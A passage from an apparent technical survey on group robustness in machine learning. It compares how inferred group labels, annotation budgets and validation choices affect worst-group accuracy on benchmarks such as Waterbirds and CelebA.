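The proof assumes that $a$ is the same for every group, but on CelebA the inferred group of blond women is almost pure and the inferred group of blond men is not. It also assumes that the outsiders in an inferred group are an average sample of all other groups, but BARACK's outsiders come only from the same class. Even if both assumptions held, the corollary would guarantee only ERM's worst-group accuracy, 39.7% on CelebA, so it could not explain an accuracy of 83.8%.

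The random-flipping experiment is stronger evidence. For each dataset, random seed and number of annotations, Sohoni and colleagues counted how many members of each true group BARACK's predictor had placed in each inferred group. They then randomly changed true labels until the counts matched, and trained Group DRO on the resulting labels. If BARACK's mistakes fell on particularly important examples, BARACK would do worse than the model trained on random mistakes. In most settings the two did about equally well.

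The flipped runs reused settings that the authors had tuned for BARACK's labels, which slightly favours BARACK. The authors mention this as a possible reason why BARACK was often a little better. The experiment shows that the mistakes in BARACK's labels do about as much harm as random ones, but not that they are random.

The exception was U-MNIST, where BARACK did worse than the model trained on random mistakes when few examples were annotated, though the gap narrowed as annotations increased. This may be because the same images are difficult for both the group predictor and the final model. An unusually shaped 8 is hard to recognize as an 8 and also hard to place among the digits from 5 to 9, so the predictor would miss the 8s that most need extra weight. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the predictor has to recognize the background, while the final model has to recognize the bird. This explanation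 is uncertain because U-CIFAR10, like U-MNIST, has no spurious attribute, yet Sohoni and colleagues report no such gap there.

Random group labels also had a gradual effect in a very different setting. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which film a user would watch next. They grouped users into ten clusters and judged each answer by comparing its reward with past rewards in the same cluster. As they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the cluster labels with random ones, the method's advantage over ordinary training shrank and then disappeared.

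Wang and colleagues' result is a poor guide to how much noise a rare group can tolerate. With ten equally large clusters, randomizing a quarter of the labels leaves each cluster about 78% pure, but randomizing a quarter of the background labels in Waterbirds would leave the inferred "waterbirds on land" group only 27% pure.

### Is purity a ceiling?

Purity limits the weight that Group DRO can give to a minority group. Even if all the weight goes to one inferred group with purity $p$, the true minority members receive only the share $p$ of it. Blond men can receive at most about 14% of the total weight from their matching cluster with GEORGE's default clusters, compared with 93% with BiT clusters.

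A ceiling on weight need not be a ceiling on accuracy, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model could rely less on gender, which would lower its error rate on blond men from 60% to 10% but raise it on blond women from 5% to 10%. In an inferred group with a purity of 0.14, the error rate would fall from 12.7% to 10%, so Group DRO would prefer the change. In a random sample of blond faces, 6% of them men, the error rate would rise from 8.3% to 10%, and the shortcut would remain attractive. The change pays off whenever

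$$50p > 5(1-p),$$

which means a purity above 9%. Past that threshold, Group DRO makes the same choice as it would with perfect groups.

Real training tolerates fewer group-label errors than the example does, because a network usually has many possible intermediate solutions, can memorize a small group, and has noisy losses on small groups. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, worst-group accuracy stayed high only while fewer than 10% of the examples had random group labels. On Waterbirds, a 10% rate corresponds to a purity of about 50%, far above the threshold in the example.

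An impure group can even have exactly the same average loss as the true group. Lemma 4 in BARACK covers a predictor that knows each example's true group probabilities and samples its labels from them. Suppose there are 900 waterbirds in open water and 100 on shorelines, and the dataset calls half of the shorelines "land" for no visible reason. The model's loss is 0.1 in open water and 1.0 on shorelines, so the true "land" group has an average loss of 1.0. A predictor that randomly calls half of the shorelines "land" produces a group with a purity of only 50%, but that group's average loss is also 1.0 because all its members are shorelines. The dilution formula would give 0.57, since it assumes that the outsiders are ordinary waterbirds on water.

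Theorem 3 in the same paper extends this to imperfect predictors. It gives the same bound as Theorem 1, but $r$ now measures the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. A predictor can therefore often be wrong about individual examples without weakening the bound, as long as its probabilities are accurate. BARACK's experiments don't test this, because they always use the most likely group. Ghosal and Li's soft labels use the same idea without random draws.

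High purity doesn't guarantee a gain. GEORGE's clusters of skin lesions without a coloured patch were 99% pure, but training on them did not improve on ERM, and neither did training on the true labels.

The evidence therefore suggests that purity is a useful correlate of worst-group accuracy mainly when the dataset and training method stay the same. On CelebA, GEORGE's purity and worst-group accuracy rose together when it clustered BiT embeddings. Across methods, the kind of outsiders in a group matters at least as much as purity. BARACK reached 83.8% worst-group accuracy on the same dataset with a group that may have been only 27% pure, and its outsiders were close to a random sample of blond women. GEORGE's default outsiders were mostly women whom the first model had trouble classifying. Outsiders can also be useful. For example, the short-haired women in GIC's groups may have helped when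 Han and Zou trained with Mixup.

### When inferred groups differ from human-defined ones

Purity and recall measure agreement with the groups that a dataset's makers chose, but clusters that disagree with those groups can be better at finding a model's failures. On ISIC, the human-defined groups are split by whether a coloured patch is present. The ERM model's AUC was 0.922 on lesions without a patch and 0.893 on the worst cluster. Its AUC on the difficult lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875, so the worst cluster gave the closer estimate of performance on them.

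On U-MNIST, the ERM model's accuracy was 93.9% on the worst digit and 92.3% on the worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the small cluster of crossed 7s. That cluster has low recall for the digit 7 because it leaves out most 7s, but it still identifies a real weakness of the model.

The opposite problem arises when a method is designed to find a kind of group that the data don't contain. Many methods assume that a shortcut causes the errors, which is true of Waterbirds and CelebA but not of U-CIFAR10, where airplanes are rare. EIIL splits the training data so that a first model's classifier is as far as possible from optimal on each part. It used group labels from the whole validation set to choose its final model. In the BARACK experiments, its worst-group accuracy was 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, far above ERM, but 85.3% on U-CIFAR10, three points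 below ERM. JTT reached 89.0% on U-CIFAR10, about the same as ERM.

CnC has a similar limitation. Sohoni and colleagues found that it did better than BARACK on CelebA but had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10, even after tuning. CnC needs examples with different spurious attributes, which these two datasets lack. GEORGE's clusters don't depend on a shortcut, and it averaged 93.4% on U-CIFAR10, though the result varied by almost 6 points between runs.

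## How many group annotations are enough

On the standard image benchmarks, annotating about 30 training and 30 validation examples from each group brings worst-group accuracy to within one to six points of what full group annotation gives. The annotator has to label far more examples than that, because finding 30 members of a rare group means looking through hundreds or thousands of common examples. Published annotation budgets usually don't count these extra labels.

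### Accuracy against the number of labels

Nam and colleagues ran SSA, which predicts missing group labels with a semi-supervised network, on smaller and smaller fractions of the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, along with the approximate numbers of labels and of rare examples among them, calculated from the group sizes.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds: labels | Waterbirds on land | Accuracy | CelebA: labels | Blond men | Accuracy |
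|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 133 | 89.0 | 19,867 | 182 | 89.8 |
| 20% | 240 | 27 | 88.9 | 3,973 | 36 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 120 | 13 | 88.9 | 1,987 | 18 | 90.0 |
| 5% | 60 | 7 | 87.1 | 993 | 8 | 86.7 |

Half of the group labels are used to train the group predictor, and the other half to select its best version. With 10% of the Waterbirds validation set, the predictor trained on 58 labeled images, six of which showed waterbirds on land. Accuracy still matched that with the full set.

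Both curves drop between the last two rows, by about two points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. The two datasets' total annotation budgets there differ by a factor of 16, but in both the rare group shrinks from between 13 and 18 examples to seven or eight. So the number of rare examples seems to matter more than the percentage of data annotated, although two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

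On text, cutting the validation set to 5% of its original size barely changed accuracy, which went from 76.6% to 76.5% on MultiNLI and from 69.9% to 69.5% on CivilComments. But these datasets are large, and 5% of MultiNLI's validation set was still 4,123 sentence pairs, about 31 of them from the rarest group.

The smallest budgets also leave out the group labels used to tune some of the settings. For the second stage on Waterbirds and CelebA, Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters from the JTT paper, which had tuned them with group-labelled data. Someone starting on a new dataset would have to choose these settings with the same 60 or 993 labels.

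Sohoni and colleagues tested BARACK with equal numbers of annotated examples from every group, using as many for validation as for training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across runs.

| Annotated training examples per group | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 93.4 ± 0.5 | 60.6 ± 3.3 | 39.7 ± 3.0 | 88.4 ± 1.4 |
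| 8 | 96.2 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 5.9 | 81.1 ± 3.2 | 90.4 ± 1.9 |
| 16 | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 86.9 ± 2.3 | 83.0 ± 4.1 | 90.5 ± 3.3 |
| 32 | 96.9 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 0.9 | 83.8 ± 2.7 | 94.5 ± 1.1 |
| 64 | 97.4 ± 0.8 | too few examples | 84.3 ± 2.0 | 95.2 ± 0.8 |
| all (Group DRO) | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 0.9 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |

Eight annotations per group close 83% of the gap between ERM and full Group DRO on CelebA and 74% on Waterbirds, but only 54% on U-MNIST and 23% on U-CIFAR10. This is likely because the predictor chooses between two groups per class on CelebA and Waterbirds, but among five on U-MNIST and among four vehicles or six animals on U-CIFAR10.

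More labels also make the result more predictable. Sohoni and colleagues drew a new set of annotated examples for each run, and on Waterbirds the standard deviation fell from 5.9 points with eight per group to 0.9 with 32. A user, who annotates only once, could easily get 77% with eight per group but would probably get between 88% and 91% with 32.

On CelebA, doubling the annotations from 32 to 64 added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, and left BARACK five points below full Group DRO. SSA reached 86.7% with eight blond men in its whole group-labelled set, half as many as BARACK used in its smallest setting. SSA had many more labels for the other groups and trained its predictor on unannotated faces, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. Still, it suggests that once a user has a few dozen rare examples, a better predictor may help more than additional labels.

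Worst-off DRO trains against the worst group assignment consistent with the known labels. When Lokhande and colleagues disclosed more group labels, its accuracy on the minority group rose at first, and at several settings it was higher than that of Group DRO trained on only the disclosed labels. The two methods reached the same accuracy at a share of labels that varied by dataset. Beyond that share, Worst-off DRO levelled off, while Group DRO kept improving until it matched training with all labels. With every label disclosed, both methods should have the same objective, so the plateau probably comes from the approximations Worst-off DRO uses to find the worst assignment.

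Worst-off DRO also needs labels to estimate each group's size, and its guarantee requires a great many for a rare group. By its formula, estimating a group's share to within half a percentage point with 97.5% confidence takes about 88,000 labels, 18 times the size of the Waterbirds training set. The formula overestimates the number needed for a small group because it ignores that estimates of small shares vary less. For a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, the 508 labels that Lokhande and colleagues kept give a standard error of about half a percentage point.

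### What the theory says about the number of labels

Let $m$ be the number of annotated examples, $n$ the number of all training examples and $q$ the rarest group's share of the data. The simplest use of the annotations is to run Group DRO on the $m$ annotated examples and ignore the rest. Lemma 1 in BARACK bounds the excess worst-group risk of this approach by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}},$$

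apart from logarithmic factors. The proof has three steps:

1. The annotated members of a group are a random sample of it. With $k$ of them, the average loss on the sample is within order $1/\sqrt k$ of the group's true loss, for every model whose parameters are bounded.
2. With high probability, the rarest group has about $qm$ annotated members, so its loss has the largest error.
3. As in the proof of BARACK's Theorem 1, errors of at most $\delta$ in the group losses make the resulting model at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one.

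The bound depends on $qm$, the number of annotated examples from the rarest group. Halving the bound takes four times as many annotations. Measured accuracy roughly follows this rule. Going from 8 to 64 annotations per group should shrink the gap to full Group DRO by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8. The table compares this prediction with the measured gaps, in percentage points, for Group DRO trained only on the annotated examples.

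| Benchmark | Gap with 8 per group | Predicted gap with 64 | Measured gap with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 31.7 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| CelebA | 32.4 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| U-CIFAR10 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Corollary 1 covers BARACK-Base, which also uses the unannotated examples in its second stage. It assumes that a perfect group predictor exists within the family of networks under consideration. The excess risk is then at most of order

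$$\frac{1}{q\sqrt m}.$$

This is larger than the bound in Lemma 1 by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$, about 11 on CelebA and 9 on Waterbirds. Adding 162,000 unannotated faces therefore weakens the theoretical guarantee.

The reason is the same base-rate problem that lowers purity. By Lemma 1, the group predictor has an error rate of order $1/\sqrt{q_g m}$ on a group with share $q_g$, so misassigned examples from that group can make up a share of order $\sqrt{q_g/m}$ of the whole dataset. For a group that makes up half the data, with $m=128$, this is about 6% of the dataset. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, so the misassigned examples could outnumber them in their inferred group. Dividing the misassigned share by $q$ gives the bound in Corollary 1. Group DRO on the annotated examples alone has no such term because its labels are correct.

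The order is reversed in the experiments, where BARACK beat Group DRO trained on the annotated examples in every setting that Sohoni and colleagues tried, including by 24 points on CelebA with eight annotations per group. Like Theorem 1, the bounds assume the worst about the predictor's mistakes and ignore the class label. They also leave out constants that depend on the network, and a ResNet-50 trained to classify hair colour from 32 faces can fit those faces in many ways that fail on others.

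Corollary 2 covers BARACK-SSL, the semi-supervised version. Many wrong predictors give different answers for an unannotated image and its distorted copy, so fewer annotations are enough to rule out the rest. Under a perfect-predictor assumption and further technical conditions, the share $\epsilon$ of all examples that the predictor misplaces shrinks to order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$. Even if every misplaced example entered the inferred rare group, the outsiders would amount to only $\epsilon/q$ of the rare group's size. This gives an excess risk of order

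$$\frac{1}{q\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{qm}.$$

The annotations now contribute $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Up to constants, both terms are smaller than the bound in Lemma 1 only if $m$ is larger than $1/q$ and smaller than $qn$, the number of rare examples in the training set. On CelebA, the range is about 117 to 1,387 annotations. On Waterbirds, no $m$ satisfies both conditions, since $1/q$ is 86 and $qn$ is 56.

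The corollary also requires $m$ to be at least of order $\sqrt n$, and $\sqrt n$ is about 400 for CelebA. The one experiment with BARACK-SSL used 80 training annotations on U-CIFAR10, where $\sqrt n$ is 190. BARACK-SSL worked well there, but this is weak evidence for the formula, which leaves the constants unspecified.

### What the labels cost

To find $r$ members of a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data, an annotator has to label about $r/p$ examples. Every example already has a class label, so the annotator can save work by labeling only within the rare group's class. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set but 5.7% of its blond faces.

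| Benchmark | Rarest group | Labels to find 32, at random | Labels to find 32, within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 2,690 | 625 |
| CelebA | blond men | 3,750 | 560 |
| U-MNIST | the digit 8 | 5,930 | 2,580 |
| U-CIFAR10 | airplanes | 5,640 | 1,900 |

These are averages. For a 95% chance of finding 32 blond men, an annotator should plan for about 730 blond faces.

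With 32 annotations per group for training and 32 for validation, BARACK nominally uses 256 labels on CelebA. Finding 64 blond men requires annotating about 1,120 blond faces, and finding 64 men and 64 women who aren't blond requires about 140 more. So BARACK realistically needs around 1,260 labels, five times the nominal number.

On Waterbirds, the minority group makes up about 5% of each class. Finding 32 minority birds in each class of the training set takes about 1,260 labels, a quarter of the 4,795 images, and yields 128 usable training annotations. Labelling every image would take less than four times as many labels and would remove the prediction errors. Labelling everything may be the better choice if the attribute can be recognized at a glance, as a background can.

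Random annotation also produces thousands of labels for the common groups. The reasoning behind Corollary 1 implies that these labels should help, because a predictor trained on more of them wrongly assigns fewer members of the common groups to the rare one. But Sohoni and colleagues found that discarding the extra labels to balance the groups did not meaningfully reduce the final accuracy.

The Waterbirds curve for SSA greatly understates how many group labels are needed when minority groups are rare. The validation set has equal numbers of each class on land and water, so waterbirds on land make up 11% of it, compared with 1.2% of the training set. A random tenth of the validation set contains about 13 of them and 47 landbirds on water. Collecting the same numbers from the training images would require group labels for about 260 waterbirds and 930 landbirds, roughly ten times the 120 labels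 that SSA used. CelebA's curve is the better guide to a new dataset, because blond men make up similar shares of its validation set (0.92%) and training set (0.85%).

### Last-layer retraining with few annotations

Last-layer retraining can use a small group-balanced set because it fits only one linear layer, but building that set can take many more group labels. DFR draws the set from half the validation data, which on CelebA gives 92 faces per group, or 368 in total. To find the 92 blond men, DFR needs group labels for all of the about 9,900 faces in that half, or at least for the 1,500 blond ones.

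In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar asked how much of this is necessary. They kept the retraining set the same size but replaced some of the worst-group examples with common examples of the same class. On CelebA, for instance, keeping 25% of the blond men leaves 23 of them, with 161 blond women and 92 faces in each of the other groups.

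Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the first 25% of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total improvement over ERM. On CelebA, finding 23 blond men takes about 400 labels among blond faces, compared with about 1,600 to find all 92. Some of the improvement comes from balancing the classes in the retraining set, which helps considerably on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, results became inconsistent below 20% of the worst-group examples, when fewer than ten remained.

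LaBonte and colleagues then dropped the group labels from retraining and balanced only the classes. They also proposed SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), which picks a small retraining set without group labels. In its best version, SELF selects the held-out examples on which the ERM model's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. SELF needs class labels for only those held-out examples, as few as 20 in some cases.

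| Method | Group labels for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | no retraining | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | none | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, classes balanced | none | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | none | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR | half the validation set | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

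On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing the classes does about as well as balancing the groups, so using group labels for retraining would add almost nothing. The Waterbirds result is again due in large part to the balanced validation set. On CelebA, retraining with group labels scores 13 points higher than class balancing and 3 points higher than SELF. SELF still uses group labels to choose its settings, although LaBonte and colleagues report that it still performs well with 1% of them.

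Class balancing can also help without extra data. LaBonte and colleagues trained on 95% of the data and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, with balanced classes in both steps. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on all the data. They did no tuning, so the procedure used no group labels. It reduced accuracy on MultiNLI, which they suspect is because the first step had 5% less data. They could not explain why refitting on a split that is just as imbalanced should help.

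*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) presents EVaLS, which also chooses settings without group labels. It selects retraining examples by their loss and compares models by their accuracy on inferred environments. Its success depends on those environments having different mixes of groups.

### Choosing which examples to annotate

Annotators can find rare examples much faster by labeling within a cluster that contains a high share of them. GEORGE's default cluster for blond men was 14% blond men, so finding 32 there would take about 230 labels instead of 560. The cluster from BiT embeddings was 93% blond men, so finding 32 would take about 35 labels. But that cluster misses a third of the blond men, and a predictor trained only on its members might fail on the others.

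Another way to build a shortlist is to pick examples on which two models disagree, as SELF does. LaBonte and colleagues found that the worst group makes up a larger share of the examples SELF picks than of the held-out data. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that an ERM model and a regularized one disagree more on minority examples, whichever of them relies more on the shortcut.

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls during training, contrary to the usual assumption that an early model is more biased. Selecting the examples that the early model got wrong gave 65.8%, compared with 79.1% for disagreement. But random selection reached 80.5%, so disagreement isn't always worth the effort. Its clearest advantage was on MultiNLI, where it scored 70.7%, compared with 65.0% for random selection. On CelebA it scored 83.9 ± 0.9, compared with 80.2 ± 6.4.

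Active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses the next examples to label, usually picks those about which the model is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Learning of Robust Models* why this can fail when the data contain a spurious correlation. In their illustration, each example has one feature that determines the label and another that is only correlated with it. The two features agree in almost all examples, so a classifier trained on them learns a boundary that depends on both. Many examples that break the correlation then lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, where the classifier is confident but wrong. Uncertainty sampling skips them and selects examples near the boundary, many of which the classifier already gets right.

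Their remedy uses metadata about each example's source, such as the camera or region a photograph came from. They measure the model's uncertainty about each unlabelled example as the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, averaged over several versions of the network with random units switched off. They average this uncertainty within each source and request labels only from the sources with the highest averages.

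Suppose one camera took 1,000 photographs with an average entropy of 0.1, including 20 ambiguous ones near the maximum of 0.69, and another took 100 photographs with an average of 0.4. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would probably label the 20 ambiguous photographs first. Under the source-level rule, labeling would start with the second camera's photographs, which are more likely to show birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. Sampling equally from every source would be simpler, but two sources can have the same mix of groups. Photographs from Spain and Portugal, for example, might show similar birds in similar places, unlike photographs from Iceland.

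Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than with standard active learning. Their labels are class labels, though, so the experiments don't measure how many group annotations the rule would save. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) also evaluates active learning by accuracy on minority groups, but it leaves out methods that need group annotations. Neither paper shows whether a fixed budget is better spent on class labels or group labels.

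### A budgeting procedure

The following procedure assumes that the user knows which attribute to annotate and already has class labels.

1. Estimate how rare the groups are by annotating 200 random examples from each class. If a minority group makes up 5% of its class, the sample should contain about ten of its members, give or take three. If it contains none, the group is probably below 1.5% of the class.

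2. Aim for 32 examples of the rarest group for training and another 32 for validation. Eight of each can work, but the result then depends heavily on which examples they are. Even with 32 validation examples, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about six points.

3. Divide the target by the group's share of its class and add 20 to 30% for bad luck. For 64 examples of a group that makes up 5% of its class, this comes to about 1,600 labels. If the class is not much larger than that, annotate all of it and skip the group predictor. The 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are such a case, since only 56 of them are on land.

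4. If the price is too high, take part of the sample from a shortlist, such as a cluster with many errors, the examples on which two models disagree, or an unfamiliar source. Draw the rest at random and keep the two parts separate. Only the random part gives an unbiased estimate of the group's size and of the predictor's recall.

5. Before buying more labels, train the group predictor on the unannotated examples as well. On U-CIFAR10, this did almost as much for BARACK as four times the annotations.

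6. Train the final model once with half the annotations and once with all of them, repeating both runs with different random seeds. If the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the next doubling will bring about 70% of the gain from the last one. Stop when that is smaller than the variation between runs. On CelebA, BARACK's successive doublings from 8 to 64 annotations per group gained 1.9, 0.8 and 0.5 points, while the standard deviation was never below 2, so eight per group would already have been a reasonable place to stop.

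## Validating a model when group labels are few or missing

Researchers use group annotations to choose the final model as well as to train a group predictor. Most papers in this literature choose the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters and the point where training stops by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A method that infers every training group by itself can therefore still depend on thousands of annotations.

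### Group labels hidden in model selection

JTT gives extra weight to the examples that a first network gets wrong. The user must choose how long that network trains and how much extra weight its errors get. If the first network trains for too long, it also fits the minority examples and leaves few useful errors. Nam and colleagues note that JTT's results are very sensitive to these settings, and JTT uses group labels only to tune them. The table gives worst-group accuracies, in percent, from JTT's own paper as the group-labelled share of the validation set shrinks.

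| Share with group labels | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |

On Waterbirds, JTT lost almost 11 points between the full validation set and the 5% set, which contains about seven waterbirds on land. SSA, which uses the labels for training as well as tuning, lost only two. JTT did better with 10% of the labels than with 20%, which suggests that luck plays a part. On CelebA, JTT lost nothing, even though the 5% set contains only eight blond men. Its figures were identical at three sizes, probably because tuning chose the same settings each time. A small validation set therefore doesn't always hurt performance, but a user can't tell in advance whether it will.

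Papers differ in whether they count validation group labels among the labels a method uses. Nam and colleagues count them for JTT, EIIL and even ERM. Han and Zou list the same three methods, along with their own GIC, as not requiring oracle group labels, with crosses for both training and validation labels. According to their caption, the marks refer only to labels used for training. In the text, they explain that they use validation group labels to decide how long to train GIC's final model, and that JTT, EIIL and other baselines also use worst-group accuracy on the validation set to tune their settings and stop early. A reader who looks only at the crosses would conclude that GIC needs no group annotations, although Han and Zou stress the importance of early stopping.

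Han and Zou tune GIC's first stage, which infers the groups, without group labels. They start with 20 epochs and a weight of 10 on the loss term that measures how much the training and comparison sets differ, then watch both terms of the loss. If the inferred attribute predicts the class less well while the difference between the sets shrinks, they reduce the number of epochs, and then the weight if that isn't enough. When the second stage uses Mixup, they copy the settings of LISA, which trains on true group labels.

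*ProME* has a clearer table, which separates methods that don't use validation group labels, use them only for selection, or use them for both fitting and selection. The table reports worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The four methods that use the labels only for selection average between 76.3% and 82.1%. XRM, which infers groups and then trains with Group DRO, uses no group labels and averages 83.1%, almost the same as Group DRO with true group labels for the training set (83.4%).

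XRM's result suggests that group labels may not be necessary for model selection, but the figures come from separate papers with different training settings, and the differences can be large. In the same table, ERM reaches 74.9% on Waterbirds without validation group labels, while Nam and colleagues report 72.6% with them.

### Worst-cluster accuracy as a substitute

GEORGE replaces the missing group labels with its clusters and keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy on its worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues didn't use validation group labels to tune GEORGE's other settings either.

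A selection metric doesn't have to equal the true worst-group accuracy, but it should rise when the true accuracy rises. The table compares the metric with the true accuracy, in percent, for an ERM model and for the model that GEORGE trained on the clusters.

| Benchmark and clusters | ERM, worst cluster | ERM, true worst group | GEORGE, worst cluster | GEORGE, true worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
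| Waterbirds, default | 76.8 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| U-MNIST, default | 92.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| CelebA, default | 56.7 | 40.3 | 70.8 | 53.7 |
| CelebA, BiT | 33.9 | 40.3 | 83.3 | 87.3 |

Worst-cluster accuracy estimates true worst-group accuracy much better than average accuracy does. On Waterbirds, ERM's average accuracy is 34 points above its true worst-group accuracy, while its worst-cluster accuracy is 13.5 points above. The default clusters overestimate worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, where cluster purity is low, and slightly underestimate it on U-MNIST. BiT clusters also underestimate it, by 4 to 6 points.

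Worst-cluster accuracy is less reliable for comparing models. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised true worst-group accuracy by 12.9 points but worst-cluster accuracy by only 1.5. Low cluster purity can explain the gap. Only 19% of the cluster that best matches waterbirds on land are such birds, so a gain of 12.9 points on them would raise the cluster's accuracy by about 2.5 points. A checkpoint that is much better for the minority group can therefore have only slightly higher worst-cluster accuracy than neighbouring checkpoints.

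On CelebA, worst-cluster accuracy with the default clusters rises by 14.1 points, close to the 13.4-point gain in true worst-group accuracy. The match is probably a coincidence, because only about 14% of the faces in the best-matching cluster are blond men. If this is also the worst cluster, their improvement accounts for about 2 of the 14 points, and the rest must come from blond women whom the first model found difficult. With BiT clusters the gains are also close, at 49.4 and 47.0 points, and there the cluster does consist mostly of blond men.

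Worst-cluster performance can improve while another group gets worse. On ISIC, the worst cluster's AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.897 and the AUC on lesions that had needed a biopsy rose from 0.875 to 0.876, but the AUC on lesions without a coloured patch fell from 0.922 to 0.912.

The mix of groups in the validation set also matters. On Waterbirds, dropping the weights that make the validation set match the training set's mix of groups raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 83.3%, almost as high as when models are selected with true group labels. Accuracy rose because minority groups are much more common in the unweighted set.

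A validation set rich in minority examples was not enough without the clusters. Selecting an ERM checkpoint by average accuracy on the same unweighted set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 60.7%. On U-MNIST, GEORGE reached 95.7% without the weights.

Sohoni and colleagues consider it realistic in many situations for training and validation data to have different mixes of groups. For example, a hospital might validate on patients from a second site. But without labels, the user can't confirm that the second set has a larger share of the rare group, and a random held-out part of the training data won't have one.

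EVaLS similarly requires its inferred environments to contain different mixes of groups. For all these methods, a few dozen group labels are better used to check whether the inferred groups match real ones than to tune directly, because they include too few examples from rare groups to rank many models.

### Ranking checkpoints after refitting the last layer

A network can have useful features and still have a poor final layer. If the user plans to refit that layer, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy before refitting may discard the best one. ProME therefore ranks checkpoints after refitting, which its researchers call repair-aware selection. It has four steps:

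1. Save the network at fixed points during training, and also save the checkpoint with the highest validation worst-group accuracy before refitting.
2. Freeze each saved network, remove its classifier and fit a new linear one on the group-labelled validation set, giving each group equal weight.
3. Choose the penalty on large weights by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the classifier on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth. Then refit on all the validation data.
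4. Compute each refitted model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set and keep the best.

One run on Waterbirds shows why it could matter whether a model is chosen before or after refitting. Before refitting, a network trained on groups split by loss reached 85.4%, and one trained on ProME's margin-based groups reached 72.3%. After refitting, the first reached 86.3% and the second 91.7%. Choosing before refitting would have selected the network that finished more than 5 points lower. However, in the three-seed comparison of similar variants, the loss split was ahead both before and after refitting, so the reversal may have been chance.

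On CelebA, the researchers kept the refitting procedure fixed and changed only the set of candidates. A single checkpoint gave 86.9%, a pool of checkpoints saved at fixed points gave 89.3%, and a random pool gave 89.9%. Having several candidates helped in these runs, but the experiment didn't compare ranking the same pool before and after refitting, so it doesn't show how much the new ranking rule contributed.

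Refitting can also shrink the differences between candidate models. On CivilComments, four variants of ProME's first stage differed by 10 points before refitting and by 0.3 afterwards. If candidates are that close, the choice of ranking rule hardly matters.

Step 4 has a more serious weakness, because it scores each classifier on the examples it was fitted to. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a linear classifier can usually separate the images perfectly whatever their labels. The penalty limits this, but a high score may still reflect a close fit to the validation images rather than good features. Ranking the checkpoints by their accuracy on the held-out fifths from step 3 would avoid the problem without more annotations.

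### How noisy worst-group accuracy is

If a model is right on a share $a$ of a group and the validation set contains $n$ members of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The next table gives this error for a true accuracy of 90%.

| Validation examples in the group | Where this number occurs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | blond men in 5% of CelebA's validation set | 10.6 |
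| 18 | blond men in 10% of it | 7.1 |
| 32 | one group in BARACK's 32-per-group setting | 5.3 |
| 133 | waterbirds on land in the full validation set | 2.6 |
| 182 | blond men in CelebA's full validation set | 2.2 |

With eight examples, the measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 12.5%. Suppose one model is 90% accurate on a group and another is 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the worse model scores higher on eight examples 17% of the time, and the two tie another 25% of the time. With 133 examples, the worse model scores higher only about 1% of the time. Two models often make mistakes on the same examples, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

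Tuning makes the problem worse because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. Trying three training lengths for JTT's first network and four weights for its errors gives 12 combinations, before counting learning rates or checkpoints. If all 12 models had a true accuracy of 80% on a group, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them got all eight examples right, again assuming independent errors. The user would select that model and record an accuracy of 100%. The score of a selected model is therefore biased upwards, and a fair estimate needs separate test data.

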